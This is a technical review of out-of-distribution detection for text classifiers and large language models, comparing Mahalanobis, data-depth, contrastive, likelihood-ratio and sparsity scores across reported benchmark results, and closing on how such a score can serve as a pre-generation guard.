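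Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) could save most of the extra memory. It leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and trains two small matrices, B and A, whose product BA is added to W. For a 768 × 768 matrix and a rank of 8, that means training 12,288 numbers instead of 589,824. If BA is kept separate from W, the same model can classify with BA and detect unfamiliar text without it, though doing both still takes two passes.

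*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, describes two related detectors for language models. One uses the unmerged LoRA weights themselves. The other compares how probable a text x is under a generative model before and after fine-tuning on familiar text:

log p_fine-tuned(x) − log p_pretrained(x).

A low value indicates an unfamiliar text, because fine-tuning has done little to make it more probable. This ratio also requires both models.

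A frozen copy detects near shifts poorly. When Uppaal and colleagues tested RoBERTa on new NewsCategory topics, the frozen model had an FPR95 of 93.9% with the Mahalanobis distance, barely better than the 95% expected by chance, and 84.5% with the nearest-neighbour score. The fine-tuned model's FPR95 was a little under 50% with either score.

The operator could reject a text if either model's detector flags it. The pair would then accept an unfamiliar text only if both detectors accepted it, so the share of unfamiliar texts accepted could not exceed the lower of the two detectors' FPR95s. However, if each detector rejects 5% of familiar texts, the pair rejects between 5% and 10%. Letting each detector accept 97.5% of familiar texts would keep the pair's rejection rate for those texts at or below 5%, but each would then accept more unfamiliar texts. Uppaal and colleagues measured the detectors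 separately, so their results don't show how well the pair would do at a fixed rejection rate.

### One distance per layer

A model computes hidden states at every layer anyway, so a detector can use them without a second pass. Xu and colleagues do this with a frozen model and unlabelled familiar texts:

1. At each layer ℓ, average the token vectors of each text.
2. Compute the marginal Mahalanobis distance M_ℓ(x) at every layer, which reduces a text to 12 numbers.
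3. Fit a one-class support vector machine, a method that learns a boundary around examples of a single class, to these numbers. It gives each layer a weight w_ℓ, and the novelty score is Σ_ℓ w_ℓ M_ℓ(x).

The method approximates a single Mahalanobis distance over all layers joined into one vector. That vector would have 9,216 dimensions, and its covariance matrix would have about 42 million distinct entries. If we ignore correlations between layers, the matrix splits into 12 blocks with about 3.5 million distinct entries in total, and the joint distance becomes a sum of 12 separate distances. The method then has to learn only the weights and the boundary.

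As printed, the optimisation problem has a useless solution, because setting every weight and the threshold to zero satisfies all the constraints and gives an objective value of zero. A standard one-class support vector machine avoids this with an objective that favours a large threshold, and the experiments presumably used that version.

The table gives AUROCs for frozen models. The far shift compares SST film reviews with four other datasets, and the near shift compares CLINC150's supported queries with its unsupported ones.

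| Model | Input to the one-class method | SST, far | CLINC150, near |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Embedding from the best single layer | 0.927 | 0.646 |
| | 12 Euclidean distances | 0.901 | 0.553 |
| | 12 Mahalanobis distances | 0.933 | 0.767 |
| RoBERTa | Embedding from the best single layer | 0.898 | 0.599 |
| | 12 Euclidean distances | 0.995 | 0.569 |
| | 12 Mahalanobis distances | 0.998 | 0.786 |

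Combining layers clearly helped RoBERTa on the far shift. On CLINC150, the improvement seems to come from the covariance matrices, since 12 Euclidean distances did worse than one layer's embedding. The single-layer baseline doesn't use a covariance matrix either, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of using more layers. Barkley and colleagues later reached 0.791 on CLINC150 with frozen BERT and one marginal Mahalanobis distance, slightly above the 0.767 from 12 distances.

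### Averaging layers and measuring depth

*Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection* (Colombo, Gomes and colleagues, 2022) presents TRUSTED, a method that works on a fine-tuned classifier. It averages a text's embeddings over all layers, then scores the text by how central that average is among the training texts of the predicted class.

The measure of centrality is a data depth, a statistic that extends the idea of a median to many dimensions. The detector draws random directions u and projects the new text and the class's training texts onto each. It counts the shares of training texts on either side of the new text and keeps the smaller share:

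depth(x) = average over u of min(share with u·x_i ≤ u·x, share with u·x_i > u·x).

If 30 of 100 training texts lie on one side and 70 on the other, that direction contributes 0.3. A text near the middle of the class has a depth close to 0.5, and one beyond all the training texts in every direction has a depth of 0. The calculation doesn't require a Gaussian distribution or an inverse matrix, but the detector must store the training embeddings or their projections.

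Colombo and colleagues trained DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT), BERT and RoBERTa on four familiar datasets and averaged the results over several checkpoints and random seeds. All the unfamiliar texts came from other datasets. These are the average AUROCs:

| Embedding | Mahalanobis distance | Data depth |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| All layers joined | 0.904 | 0.961 |
| Average of all layers | 0.812 | 0.970 |

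Depth outperformed the last-layer Mahalanobis distance only when it used several layers. Its lead was largest on SST-2, where it scored 0.938 against 0.863. On TREC-10, a set of questions sorted by answer type, the Mahalanobis distance scored higher, at 0.990 against 0.976. It also overtook depth on RoBERTa after 10,000 training steps.

Averaging over layers made the Mahalanobis distance much worse here, although it improved Chen, Bi and colleagues' detector, which averaged over both layers and tokens. Colombo and colleagues suggest that layer averages don't follow the Gaussian distribution that the Mahalanobis distance assumes. Differences in how the two groups chose tokens or estimated the covariance could also contribute.

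Depth has its own weakness, as the points A = (1, 0) and B = (4, 1) from the worked example show. With Gaussian classes, A has a depth of about 0.02 and B about 0.19, while 95% of familiar texts have a depth above roughly 0.06. The detector therefore rejects A and accepts B, as Euclidean distance does. B is five standard deviations from its class mean along the second axis, but few random directions lie close enough to that axis to reveal it.

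### Where texts first look abnormal

Unfamiliar texts can look abnormal in the first layers of a fine-tuned classifier, well before the layer most detectors use. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Understanding, Detecting, and Separating Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Samples in Text Classification*, fitted class means and a shared covariance matrix at every layer of fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa models. The familiar datasets were IMDB, SST-2 and AG News, which contains news articles in four categories. Texts from other datasets looked abnormal from layer 1. Layer 2 separated them best in every combination, and its lowest AUROC was around 0.85. In the IMDB classifier, SST-2 and Yelp reviews came to resemble IMDB reviews in deeper layers, while news articles could remain distinct.

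Adversarial texts followed a different pattern. Chiang and Lee used four attacks that replace words with synonyms until the classifier changes its answer. The altered texts could not be told apart from familiar ones until around layer 10. Detection usually worked best at the last layer, with AUROCs of at least 0.8 for two attacks and 0.7 for a harder one. This makes sense if the substitutions preserve most of a text's vocabulary and topic but disturb the features the classifier uses for its final decision.

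Chiang and Lee therefore use the layer-2 score to catch unfamiliar texts, then threshold the softmax probability to catch adversarial ones. The layer-2 score had AUROCs of 0.86 to 1.00 even with adversarial texts counted as acceptable. Softmax probability then separated adversarial from familiar texts with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.98, though Chiang and Lee assumed that the layer-2 score had already removed every unfamiliar text. The method needs no second model, and a system could skip the remaining ten layers for any text it rejects at layer 2.

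The best layer varies by setting. With SST as the familiar data, Xu and colleagues' best single layer was the last. They used frozen models and gave the raw embeddings to the one-class method, whereas Chiang and Lee used fine-tuned models and a covariance matrix. Chiang and Lee also didn't test new classes from the same source. On CLINC150, Xu and colleagues' single-layer AUROCs were between 0.51 and 0.65 at every layer, so using an earlier layer alone is unlikely to detect near shifts reliably.

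### A contrastive loss with a margin

Changing the objective avoids the need for extra models or layers. Zhou, Liu and Chen (2021), in *Contrastive Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pretrained Transformers*, add a loss that pulls texts of the same class together and pushes different classes apart until they are separated by a margin ξ. For a batch of M texts with d-dimensional embeddings h_i, let P(i) be the other texts in text i's class and N(i) the texts from other classes:

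L_pos = Σ_i (1/|P(i)|) Σ_{p∈P(i)} ‖h_i − h_p‖²

L_neg = Σ_i (1/|N(i)|) Σ_{n∈N(i)} max(0, ξ − ‖h_i − h_n‖²)

L_margin = (L_pos + L_neg)/(dM)

Training minimises the ordinary classification loss plus λL_margin, with λ = 2 in the main experiments. The margin ξ is the largest squared distance between two texts of the same class in the batch. If ξ is 4, a pair of texts from different classes gets a penalty of 1 when their squared distance is 3, and no penalty when it is 4 or more.

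L_pos directly encourages the first property of neural collapse, because the average squared distance between two independent texts of a class is twice the class's total variance. Yet it improved detection in Zhou and colleagues' tests on RoBERTa-large, which suggests that tight classes alone do not hide unfamiliar texts. The table gives the average FPR95 of the Mahalanobis distance on texts from other tasks, including for the supervised contrastive loss that Uppaal and colleagues later used.

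| Familiar data | Ordinary loss | Supervised contrastive | Margin-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 18.3% | 26.6% | 0.6% |
| IMDB | 0.7% | 2.0% | 0% |
| TREC-10 | 2.7% | 1.9% | 0.4% |
| 20 Newsgroups | 7.3% | 11.6% | 6.0% |

The margin-based loss changed classification accuracy by at most 0.3 percentage points. However, Zhou and colleagues did not count IMDB and SST-2 as unfamiliar to each other, since both contain positive and negative reviews. Their results therefore leave out this background shift, which is one of the cases where ordinary fine-tuning harms detection most.

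The benefit of the margin-based loss also depends on the score. In Uppaal and colleagues' comparison, replacing the ordinary loss with the margin-based loss reduced the share of SST-2 reviews accepted by a detector for newsgroup posts from 8.7% to 1.5% with the Mahalanobis distance, but increased it from 15.5% to 71.3% with the nearest-neighbour score. The reviews may differ from the posts mainly in directions along which the posts hardly vary. The Mahalanobis distance amplifies differences in those directions, but the nearest-neighbour score does not.

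New classes remained difficult to detect. Zhou and colleagues held back one class at random and averaged over five trials. The margin-based loss raised the Mahalanobis AUROC from 0.772 to 0.785 on 20 Newsgroups and from 0.755 to 0.766 on TREC-10, but the FPR95 on TREC-10 also rose, from 56.1% to 61.3%.

### Adapting to the domain without labels

Xu and colleagues tried two ways of training the encoder on familiar text without task labels. One continues BERT's or RoBERTa's pretraining by hiding words in the familiar texts and predicting them. The other trains the model to distinguish familiar texts from an equal number of sentences from Wikipedia and a book collection. After either kind of training, the detector combines the distances from the 12 layers as before.

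On CLINC150, RoBERTa's AUROC rose from 0.786 to 0.801 with training to predict hidden words, to 0.805 with training to distinguish the two collections, and to 0.844 with both. On the far shift from SST, the AUROC was already 0.998 and rose to 0.999. Using the new binary classifier's own confidence as the score gave an AUROC of only 0.621 on CLINC150 and 0.737 on SST, so the improvement depends on measuring distances in the adapted embeddings.

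Adaptation alone doesn't produce an intent classifier. Uppaal and colleagues tested ordinary fine-tuning on 20 Newsgroups with and without hidden-word training beforehand. Accuracy was 86.1% with the hidden-word training and 85.8% without it, but detection of far shifts was no better overall. An operator who wants the gains from adaptation may therefore need to run the adapted encoder alongside a separate classifier.

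### Remedies compared

The figures in this table come from different models and datasets, so they can't be used to rank the remedies. Scores between 0 and 1 are AUROCs.

| Remedy | Far shift | Near shift | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | Same as the frozen encoder | Same as the frozen encoder, often weak | 61% against 86% on 20 Newsgroups | Very little training, one model |
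| Frozen copy beside the classifier | FPR95 of 0% to 1.2% with 20 Newsgroups | FPR95 of 93.9% on new NewsCategory topics | Unchanged | Second pass, and up to twice the memory |
| 12 distances from a frozen model | 0.998 on SST | 0.786 on CLINC150 | Needs a separate classifier | 12 covariance matrices and a second model |
| Layer average and data depth | 0.970, against 0.938 for last-layer Mahalanobis | No result | Unchanged | Stored training embeddings or projections |
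| Layer-2 score | 0.86 to 1.00 | No result | Unchanged | One covariance matrix |
| Margin-based loss | Average FPR95 falls from 7.3% to 1.7% | 0.766 and 0.785 | Within 0.3 points | Fine-tuning with an extra loss |
| Adaptation without labels | 0.998 to 0.999 on SST | 0.786 to 0.844 on CLINC150 | Needs a separate classifier | Extra training and a second model |
| Reduced-rank distance (*ReMaD*) | Images only | Images only | 73% to 97% on images | No training, 2 to 6 MB per dataset |

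## Do the findings hold for large generative models?

The findings hold in part for large generative models. Frozen generative models detect most far shifts almost perfectly, as frozen RoBERTa often does, and fine-tuning improves their detection of new classes. Fine-tuning did not noticeably harm far-shift detection when the model learned to write out the label, but the tests did not include the pair of datasets on which fine-tuning harmed RoBERTa's detection most. Much of the evidence comes from models with 13 billion parameters or fewer.

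### How a decoder classifies

A generative model such as Llama is a decoder, so the last token's representation usually stands for the whole text. Its output layer assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary, not to the classes of the task. An operator can replace that layer with a classifier or train the model to answer with the name of the class.

Liu and colleagues mainly did the latter. They added a short template that marks where the answer begins, then trained the model to raise the probability of the correct label's tokens y₁, y₂ and so on:

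p(label | text) = Π_i p(y_i | text, y₁, …, y_(i−1)).

The softmax score used only the first token of each class name, such as "posi" for "positive", so any class whose first token clashed with another's had to be renamed. Because the softmax covers the whole vocabulary, it can in principle give every class a low probability, which a classifier with a fixed list of classes cannot do.

The distance scores are computed as before, using the last token's hidden state as the embedding. The model predicts the first token of the label from that position, so training on labels still shapes the embedding directly.

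### Frozen LLaMA models

Liu and colleagues tested the original LLaMA models, with 7 to 65 billion parameters. For far shifts, they used 20 Newsgroups or SST-2 as familiar text and other datasets as unfamiliar text. For near shifts, they treated half of the banking or travel intents in CLINC150 as unfamiliar. The table gives AUROCs for the frozen models.

| Familiar data | Score | 7B | 13B | 30B | 65B |
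|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups (far) | Mahalanobis | 0.997 | 0.996 | 0.995 | 1.000 |
| | Softmax probability | 0.441 | 0.622 | 0.533 | 0.616 |
| SST-2 (far) | Mahalanobis | 0.991 | 0.992 | 0.994 | 0.991 |
| | Softmax probability | 0.905 | 0.939 | 0.881 | 0.776 |
| Banking (near) | Mahalanobis | 0.896 | 0.905 | 0.895 | 0.951 |
| | Cosine | 0.891 | 0.903 | 0.910 | 0.956 |
| Travel (near) | Mahalanobis | 0.895 | 0.942 | 0.926 | 0.959 |
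| | Cosine | 0.887 | 0.922 | 0.928 | 0.976 |

The distances detected far shifts nearly perfectly at every model size. Softmax probability did poorly on 20 Newsgroups, probably because a frozen model has not been trained to answer with the class names.

Liu and colleagues conclude that near detection improves with scale, but the improvement is uneven. On banking, the Mahalanobis distance did no better at 30 billion parameters than at 7 billion, and most of the gain came with the 65-billion model. That model's FPR95 was 25.5%, against 56.8% for the smallest model. A single large model is weak evidence for a trend, but the travel results also support it.

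The far-shift results face the same objection as the RoBERTa results, because the datasets differ in length and layout as well as subject. Liu and colleagues did not test SST-2 against IMDB, since both contain film reviews labelled by sentiment. The results therefore provide little evidence about pure background shifts.

Numerical precision mattered too. With SST-2 as the familiar data, the 7-billion-parameter model's Mahalanobis AUROC was 0.991 at 32-bit precision and 0.990 at 16-bit, but 0.955 at 8-bit.

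### Fine-tuning by generating the label

Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model with LoRA, varying the number of training examples per class. They fitted the detector on the same small number of examples.

| Familiar data | Examples per class | Accuracy | Mahalanobis AUROC | Cosine AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 1 | 53.5% | 0.500 | 0.954 |
| | 5 | 66.4% | 0.878 | 0.973 |
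| | 10 | 85.7% | 0.967 | 0.991 |
| | All | 97.6% | 0.993 | 0.993 |
| Banking | 1 | 58.9% | 0.500 | 0.905 |
| | 5 | 88.2% | 0.863 | 0.962 |
| | 10 | 94.9% | 0.937 | 0.968 |
| | All | 97.3% | 0.958 | 0.964 |

Fine-tuning on all the data raised the Mahalanobis AUROC on banking from 0.896 to 0.958, slightly above that of the frozen 65-billion-parameter model. It barely changed the Mahalanobis AUROC on far shifts, which went from 0.991 to 0.993 on SST-2 and from 0.997 to 0.995 on 20 Newsgroups. But it raised the AUROC of softmax probability on 20 Newsgroups from 0.441 to 0.959.

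The Mahalanobis distance fell to chance on all four datasets with one example per class. This happens because each class mean is then the example itself, so every within-class difference is zero and S_W is the zero matrix. Its pseudo-inverse is also zero, so every text gets a distance of 0, and the AUROC is exactly 0.5 when ties count as one half. The cosine score doesn't use a covariance matrix and still reached 0.954 on SST-2, although the model classified reviews barely better than chance.

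Other models of similar size gave comparable results on banking after fine-tuning. The Mahalanobis AUROC was 0.921 for OPT-6.7B, an older open model, and 0.967 for Llama 2 7B, compared with 0.821 for RoBERTa-large. RoBERTa-large accepted most questions about bills as questions about bank balances, while LLaMA usually told them apart.

#### Generating a label or adding a classifier

To test whether the training method matters, Liu and colleagues replaced LLaMA's output layer with a classifier and trained it on SST-2. All the detectors did worse than with generative fine-tuning, especially those using distance scores. They conclude that training a model to generate the label makes it less prone to the decline that Uppaal and colleagues found in RoBERTa. In Liu and colleagues' two-dimensional plots, the familiar texts split into clusters by class, but the unfamiliar texts stayed clearly apart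 from them.

The comparison covers one dataset, and the resistance to overfitting is only partial. Liu and colleagues saw signs of overfitting on far shifts when training continued, especially in the scores based on output probabilities.

A new classifier's random weights may explain the difference, because they can cause distortion at the start of training. The language model's output layer already has useful weights for words such as "positive". Researchers could test this explanation by starting the new classifier with the output-layer weights of the label tokens. If the random weights caused the difference, it should then mostly disappear.

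### Does isotropy explain the cosine score?

Liu and colleagues argue that cosine distance works well because LLaMA's embeddings are isotropic, meaning that they spread out in all directions instead of crowding into a narrow cone. They measured the opposite property, anisotropy, as the average cosine between the embeddings of pairs of texts. On CLINC150, this average was 0.47 for LLaMA-7B (an angle of about 62°) and 0.999 for RoBERTa-large (about 2.4°). Fully isotropic embeddings would have an average near 0, so LLaMA's embeddings are much less anisotropic than RoBERTa's but are not isotropic.

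A high average cosine need not hurt detection. Suppose every embedding has length 1 and the same shared component, so that u_i = √c·m + √(1 − c)·v_i, where m is the shared direction and v_i is a unit vector at right angles to it. Then

cos(u_i, u_j) = c + (1 − c)·cos(v_i, v_j).

The shared component narrows the range of the cosines but doesn't change their order. So a detector that ranks texts by their cosine to the nearest familiar text has the same AUROC at c = 0.47 as at c = 0.999, apart from rounding. Anisotropy can make detection worse only if the shared component varies between texts in a way that obscures the other differences.

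The results also fit the explanation poorly. With 20 Newsgroups as the familiar data, frozen RoBERTa-large had a cosine AUROC of 0.998, the same as LLaMA-7B. The SST-2 results fit better, with 0.919 for RoBERTa and 0.990 for LLaMA, but the models also differ in size, pretraining data and the token that represents the text.

Liu and colleagues also attribute fine-tuned RoBERTa's errors on banking intents to anisotropy. But Uppaal and colleagues found that, on topic data, fine-tuning moved RoBERTa-base's class means from nearly the same direction to about 90° apart. The fine-tuned model that made the banking errors may therefore no longer have the frozen model's narrow cone of representations.

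Across the four frozen models and four familiar datasets, Mahalanobis distance had a higher AUROC than cosine distance in ten cases and a lower one in five, with one tie. But cosine distance did better in all twelve comparisons with one, five or ten examples per class. Its main advantage seems to be that it needs no covariance matrix, which is hard to estimate from a few texts.

### Detection without labels on Qwen3

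Barkley and colleagues tested newer decoders, the Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They kept the models frozen, averaged the token vectors instead of taking the last one, and compared two detectors that use no class labels.

The first is the marginal Mahalanobis distance, which fits one Gaussian to all the familiar embeddings. The second, ReSCOPED, examines the density of familiar embeddings around a new one. It trains a small diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise, on the familiar embeddings. From this network it estimates the gradient s(z) of the log density at an embedding z, then computes

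T(z) = ‖s(z)‖² / κ(z), where κ(z) = −Tr(∇s(z)).

For a standard Gaussian in d dimensions, s(z) = −z and κ(z) = d, so T(z) = ‖z‖²/d, and nearly all familiar points have a T close to 1. ReSCOPED treats a point as novel if its T is unusually high or low. A point at the mean has T = 0, so ReSCOPED would treat it as novel, even though it would be the most familiar point by Mahalanobis distance.

The table gives the AUROCs, with frozen BERT for comparison. CLINC150 tests unsupported queries, and SST tests film reviews against text from other collections.

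| Model | CLINC150, Mahalanobis | CLINC150, ReSCOPED | SST, Mahalanobis | SST, ReSCOPED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.791 | 0.815 | 0.965 | 0.802 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.856 | 0.856 | 0.939 | 0.764 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.867 | 0.861 | 0.934 | 0.876 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.903 | 0.900 | 0.951 | 0.949 |

Barkley and colleagues conclude that the gap between the detectors narrows as models grow. For text, the evidence comes mainly from SST, where the gap shrinks from 0.175 to 0.002. On CLINC150, the two detectors were already level when applied to the smallest Qwen3 model. Larger models clearly helped on CLINC150, but on SST the Mahalanobis distance worked best with BERT, the oldest and smallest model in the table.

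Averaging a text's token representations can hide that the text is unfamiliar. *AP-OOD* (2026) illustrates this with familiar and unfamiliar token sequences that have the same mean. For example, if the tokens of a familiar text lie at −2 and +2 and those of an unfamiliar text all lie at 0, both texts average to 0, so no distance between averages can separate them. Using only the last token's hidden state avoids this problem, but that state also serves to predict the next word.

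### Comparing two likelihoods

A generative model offers a signal that needs no embedding at all: the probability it assigns to the text. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, compare this probability before and after fine-tuning on familiar text. Their novelty score is the ratio

S(x) = p_pretrained(x) / p_fine-tuned(x).

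The Neyman–Pearson lemma justifies this ratio. If we knew the distributions of familiar and unfamiliar text, the best possible test would threshold p_unfamiliar(x)/p_familiar(x). The fine-tuned model estimates the denominator. The distribution of unfamiliar text isn't known in advance, so the pretrained model, as a model of language in general, replaces the numerator.

The logarithm of the score is a sum over the tokens x_t:

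log S(x) = Σ_t [log p_pretrained(x_t | x_<t) − log p_fine-tuned(x_t | x_<t)].

No class means, covariance or labels enter the calculation. Collapsed classes are therefore no direct obstacle, and the fine-tuning needs only unlabelled familiar text.

#### Why the ratio beats the likelihood

Suppose fine-tuning raises the average log-probability of a familiar token from −3 to −2.5 and leaves unfamiliar tokens at −3. Under the fine-tuned model, a familiar post of 200 tokens has a log-likelihood of −500, and an unfamiliar review of 20 tokens has a log-likelihood of −60. The likelihood alone makes the familiar post look more novel because it is longer. The log ratio is −100 for the post and 0 for the review, so it correctly ranks the review as more novel.

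This reversal occurred in the experiments with 20 Newsgroups as the familiar data and SST-2 as the unfamiliar data. The likelihood under a fine-tuned Llama 2 7B had an AUROC of 0.008, while the ratio had 1.000. Length still affects the ratio, since a familiar text of 20 tokens would score only −10 in the example, so long familiar posts are easy to tell from short unfamiliar reviews. But the ratio also had an AUROC of 1.000 with IMDB reviews as the unfamiliar data, and these are often as long as newsgroup posts. Frozen RoBERTa had already reached 0.990 on that pair, which left little room for improvement.

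Near shifts give a more informative comparison. Zhang and colleagues used the same data splits to rerun Podolskiy and colleagues' Mahalanobis method, which uses class labels.

| Familiar data | Likelihood, 7B | Ratio, 7B | Ratio, 13B | Mahalanobis with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD | 0.960 | 0.994 | 0.994 | 0.998 |
| SNIPS | 0.912 | 0.993 | 0.995 | 0.978 |
| CLINC150 | 0.821 | 0.917 | 0.915 | 0.982 |

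The ratio beat the labelled method only on SNIPS, where Zhang and colleagues held back one pair of intents. Podolskiy and colleagues had found that SNIPS results vary with the choice of held-back intents by about as much as the ratio's lead. On CLINC150, the labelled method did much better. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the labels carry more information when there are 150 classes. Another possible reason is that fine-tuning makes the wording of requests to an assistant more probable in general, including requests the assistant does not support.

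The ratio's score of 0.917 on CLINC150 is also close to the 0.903 that Barkley and colleagues obtained with a distance on frozen Qwen3-4B. The models and test procedures differ, but the ratio has no obvious large advantage over a distance when neither uses labels.

#### Spam and questions

The assumption that unfamiliar text looks like ordinary language can fail. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on legitimate messages and tested it on spam. On the Enron email collection, the ratio had an AUROC of 0.991, compared with 0.721 for the likelihood. On text messages, the likelihood did better, with an AUROC of 0.960 compared with 0.866 for the ratio. Spammers often misspell words to evade filters. A misspelling is improbable under both the fine-tuned and the pretrained model, so much of its effect cancels in the ratio. When Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned the pretrained model on spam,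 the ratio's AUROC on text messages rose to 1.000, but this requires examples of spam.

Short questions caused a different problem. Zhang and colleagues used MetaMath, a Llama 2 model fine-tuned for mathematics, with MATH problems as familiar text and SQuAD reading-comprehension questions as unfamiliar text. The ratio for the question alone had an AUROC of 0.214, which is worse than chance. They therefore also scored the answer MetaMath generated, because the model tends to answer unrelated questions with needless calculations.

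For mathematics, the ratio for the answer alone had an AUROC of 0.638, and the ratio for the answer given the question had 0.739. For a legal model tested against the same SQuAD questions, the AUROCs were 0.908 and 0.392. The best version for mathematics was therefore worse than chance for law. The answer-only ratio was above chance in both cases, but an operator without unfamiliar examples would struggle to choose between the two ratios.

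### When one Gaussian fits badly

When a model is a classifier, a distance detector can use the class labels to fit a separate mean for each class. Translation and open-ended dialogue have no such classes, so the detector usually fits one Gaussian to all familiar inputs. Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo (2022) argue in *RAINPROOF* that a single Gaussian is a poor model for text generation. They plotted embeddings from translation models in two dimensions and found several separate groups. As with the marginal distance in the worked example, the centre of such data can be empty, and the detector will score a text that falls there as familiar.

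Their alternative averages the model's next-token distributions over the generated output, then finds the smallest divergence between this average and the averages for familiar texts. A new text therefore needs to resemble only one familiar text to count as familiar, and the number of groups does not matter.

The single Gaussian did not fail outright, and on language shifts it did better than this alternative. Darrin and colleagues tested translation models on unexpected languages and subjects, and a dialogue model on unexpected conversations:

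| Shift | Mahalanobis AUROC | Comparison with familiar outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Subject | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Dialogue | 0.84 | 0.86 |

Most of these models have a separate encoder for the input. Darrin and colleagues also tested BLOOMZ, a large multilingual decoder-only model, with German as the unfamiliar language. Mahalanobis distance gave an AUROC of 0.66, and comparing output distributions raised it to 0.71.

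Barkley and colleagues' results show that a single Gaussian can work even when the data contain several groups. The marginal distance reached 0.903 with Qwen3-4B on CLINC150, which has 150 intents. Differences between groups inflate the variance only in the directions that separate them, so the detector can still pick up deviations in other directions.

### When unfamiliar texts form a tight cluster

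A single Gaussian can also rank texts backwards. *Useful Features, Backward Scores* (Saghir, 2026) studied five small decoders from the Qwen3, Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 and SmolLM2 families, with 360 million to 4 billion parameters. Saghir used nine features that summarise how the hidden states change from layer to layer, instead of a text embedding. The detector measured each text's Mahalanobis distance from the mean of the familiar texts.

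With ordinary tweets as familiar text and hateful ones as unfamiliar text, this distance had an AUROC of 0.444 on Qwen3-0.6B, which means it tended to be smaller for hateful tweets than for ordinary ones. A linear classifier trained on labelled examples scored 0.644 on the same features, so they did contain information about the difference. The distance was also reversed in new tests on toxic comments (0.467) and ironic tweets (0.435).

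The cause lies in how the mean squared distance of a group splits into two parts:

mean squared distance = squared distance of the group's centre + spread around that centre.

Suppose familiar texts have a standard deviation of 1 in each of nine dimensions, so their mean squared distance from their centre is 9. If the unfamiliar texts are centred 1 unit away but have a standard deviation of only 0.8, their mean squared distance from that same point is 1 + 9 × 0.64 = 6.76. They look more familiar on average even though their centre is farther out. Saghir found this pattern in the hateful tweets. Expanding their cluster to match the spread of the ordinary tweets raised the AUROC from 0.444 to 0.545.

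The failure depends on the task. In ten further tests, five AUROCs were clearly above chance, including 0.687 for news topics, and none was clearly below it. Toxicity and irony also differ from the new intents and topics used in most detection benchmarks. Saghir found that distances at the end of the trajectory worked better for new intents and topics.

Saghir also compared texts of similar length, which changed the results for some scores a lot. D²HScore, an adapted hallucination detector, separated spam from other text messages with an AUROC of 0.919, but this fell to 0.530 after length matching. Another score fell only from 0.890 to 0.828. The larger LLaMA and Qwen3 experiments did not control for length.

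### Sparser hidden states

Most of the scores so far depend on where a hidden state lies. Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, instead measured how evenly its coordinates share the total length. Their main measure is the share of the squared length in the largest k% of coordinates:

S_k(h) = Σ_(largest k%) h_i² / Σ_i h_i².

With k = 10, the value is 0.1 if all coordinates have the same size and 1 if all coordinates outside the largest tenth are zero. Higher values mean a sparser vector. The measure does not depend on the vector's length, so it can vary even where normalisation fixes that length.

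Jin and colleagues examined Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with up to about 70 billion parameters. On average, the last token's final hidden state became sparser with harder mathematics problems, additional wrong answer choices, longer contexts, and contexts that contradicted what the model had learned. In the last case, the share held by the top 10% of coordinates rose by about 0.05 in Qwen2.5-3B.

These are differences between averages, and Jin and colleagues acknowledge that single inputs are noisy. They report p-values below 10⁻¹¹⁷ for 10,000 mathematics problems. In a sample that large, a correlation of about 0.23 would produce such a p-value but explain only about 5% of the variation between problems, so a highly significant trend can still be a weak detector.

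A hard mathematics problem may also come from a source familiar to the model, so difficulty doesn't imply unfamiliarity. Prompt length is another possible cause, because extra answer choices and longer contexts both increase it. This objection applies less to the contradictory contexts, because Jin and colleagues compared them with truthful contexts for the same questions.

#### The proposed explanation

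Jin and colleagues suggest that training makes the hidden states of familiar inputs denser. They trained small transformers on artificial facts and tracked their hidden states. In the largest model, with 1.34 billion parameters, the share held by the top 5% of coordinates rose from about 0.275 to 0.318 over the first 1,300 steps, then fell to 0.278 by step 5,000. They interpret the rise as the model selecting a few useful features, and the fall as the model spreading well-learned patterns over many features. Unfamiliar inputs would miss much of this second phase, so their hidden states would stay sparse.

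If so, the gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs should widen during the second phase. In the reported values, it shrank slightly, from 0.56 percentage points at step 1,500 to 0.51 at step 2,500. Between those steps, the share fell from 30.28% to 29.60% for memorised facts and from 30.84% to 30.11% for unfamiliar combinations of rules, so both became denser by similar amounts. The later checkpoints might look different, but these figures do not support the explanation.

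### Which models remain untested?

The largest model with a measured detection score in these experiments is the frozen LLaMA-65B, released in 2023. The results for generating labels come from models of about 7 billion parameters, the likelihood-ratio results go up to 13 billion, and the Qwen3 results go up to 4 billion. Jin and colleagues tested models of up to about 70 billion parameters, but they measured average sparsity, not how well sparsity separates individual texts.

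The experiments also leave out mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their weights, and proprietary frontier systems, whose hidden states outside researchers normally cannot read. In models that write out long reasoning before they answer, the last token of the prompt may no longer be the best one to examine. Jin and colleagues found that their sparsity pattern was less stable when they asked models to reason step by step.

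## How do these scores perform as a guard on a deployed system?

A distance score needs little enough computation to run on every message, but most of its alarms may be false in ordinary traffic because unfamiliar messages, which are common in benchmarks, are often rare in practice. Operators have published few results from live systems, so most of the evidence comes from recorded messages and public datasets.

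### Placement and cost

A generative model first processes the whole prompt in one pass, called prefill, and then writes the answer token by token. The hidden states that a detector needs exist by the end of prefill, so the detector can score the message before the model writes anything. If the score is too high, the system can refuse, give a fallback reply, pass the message to another model or hold it for human review.

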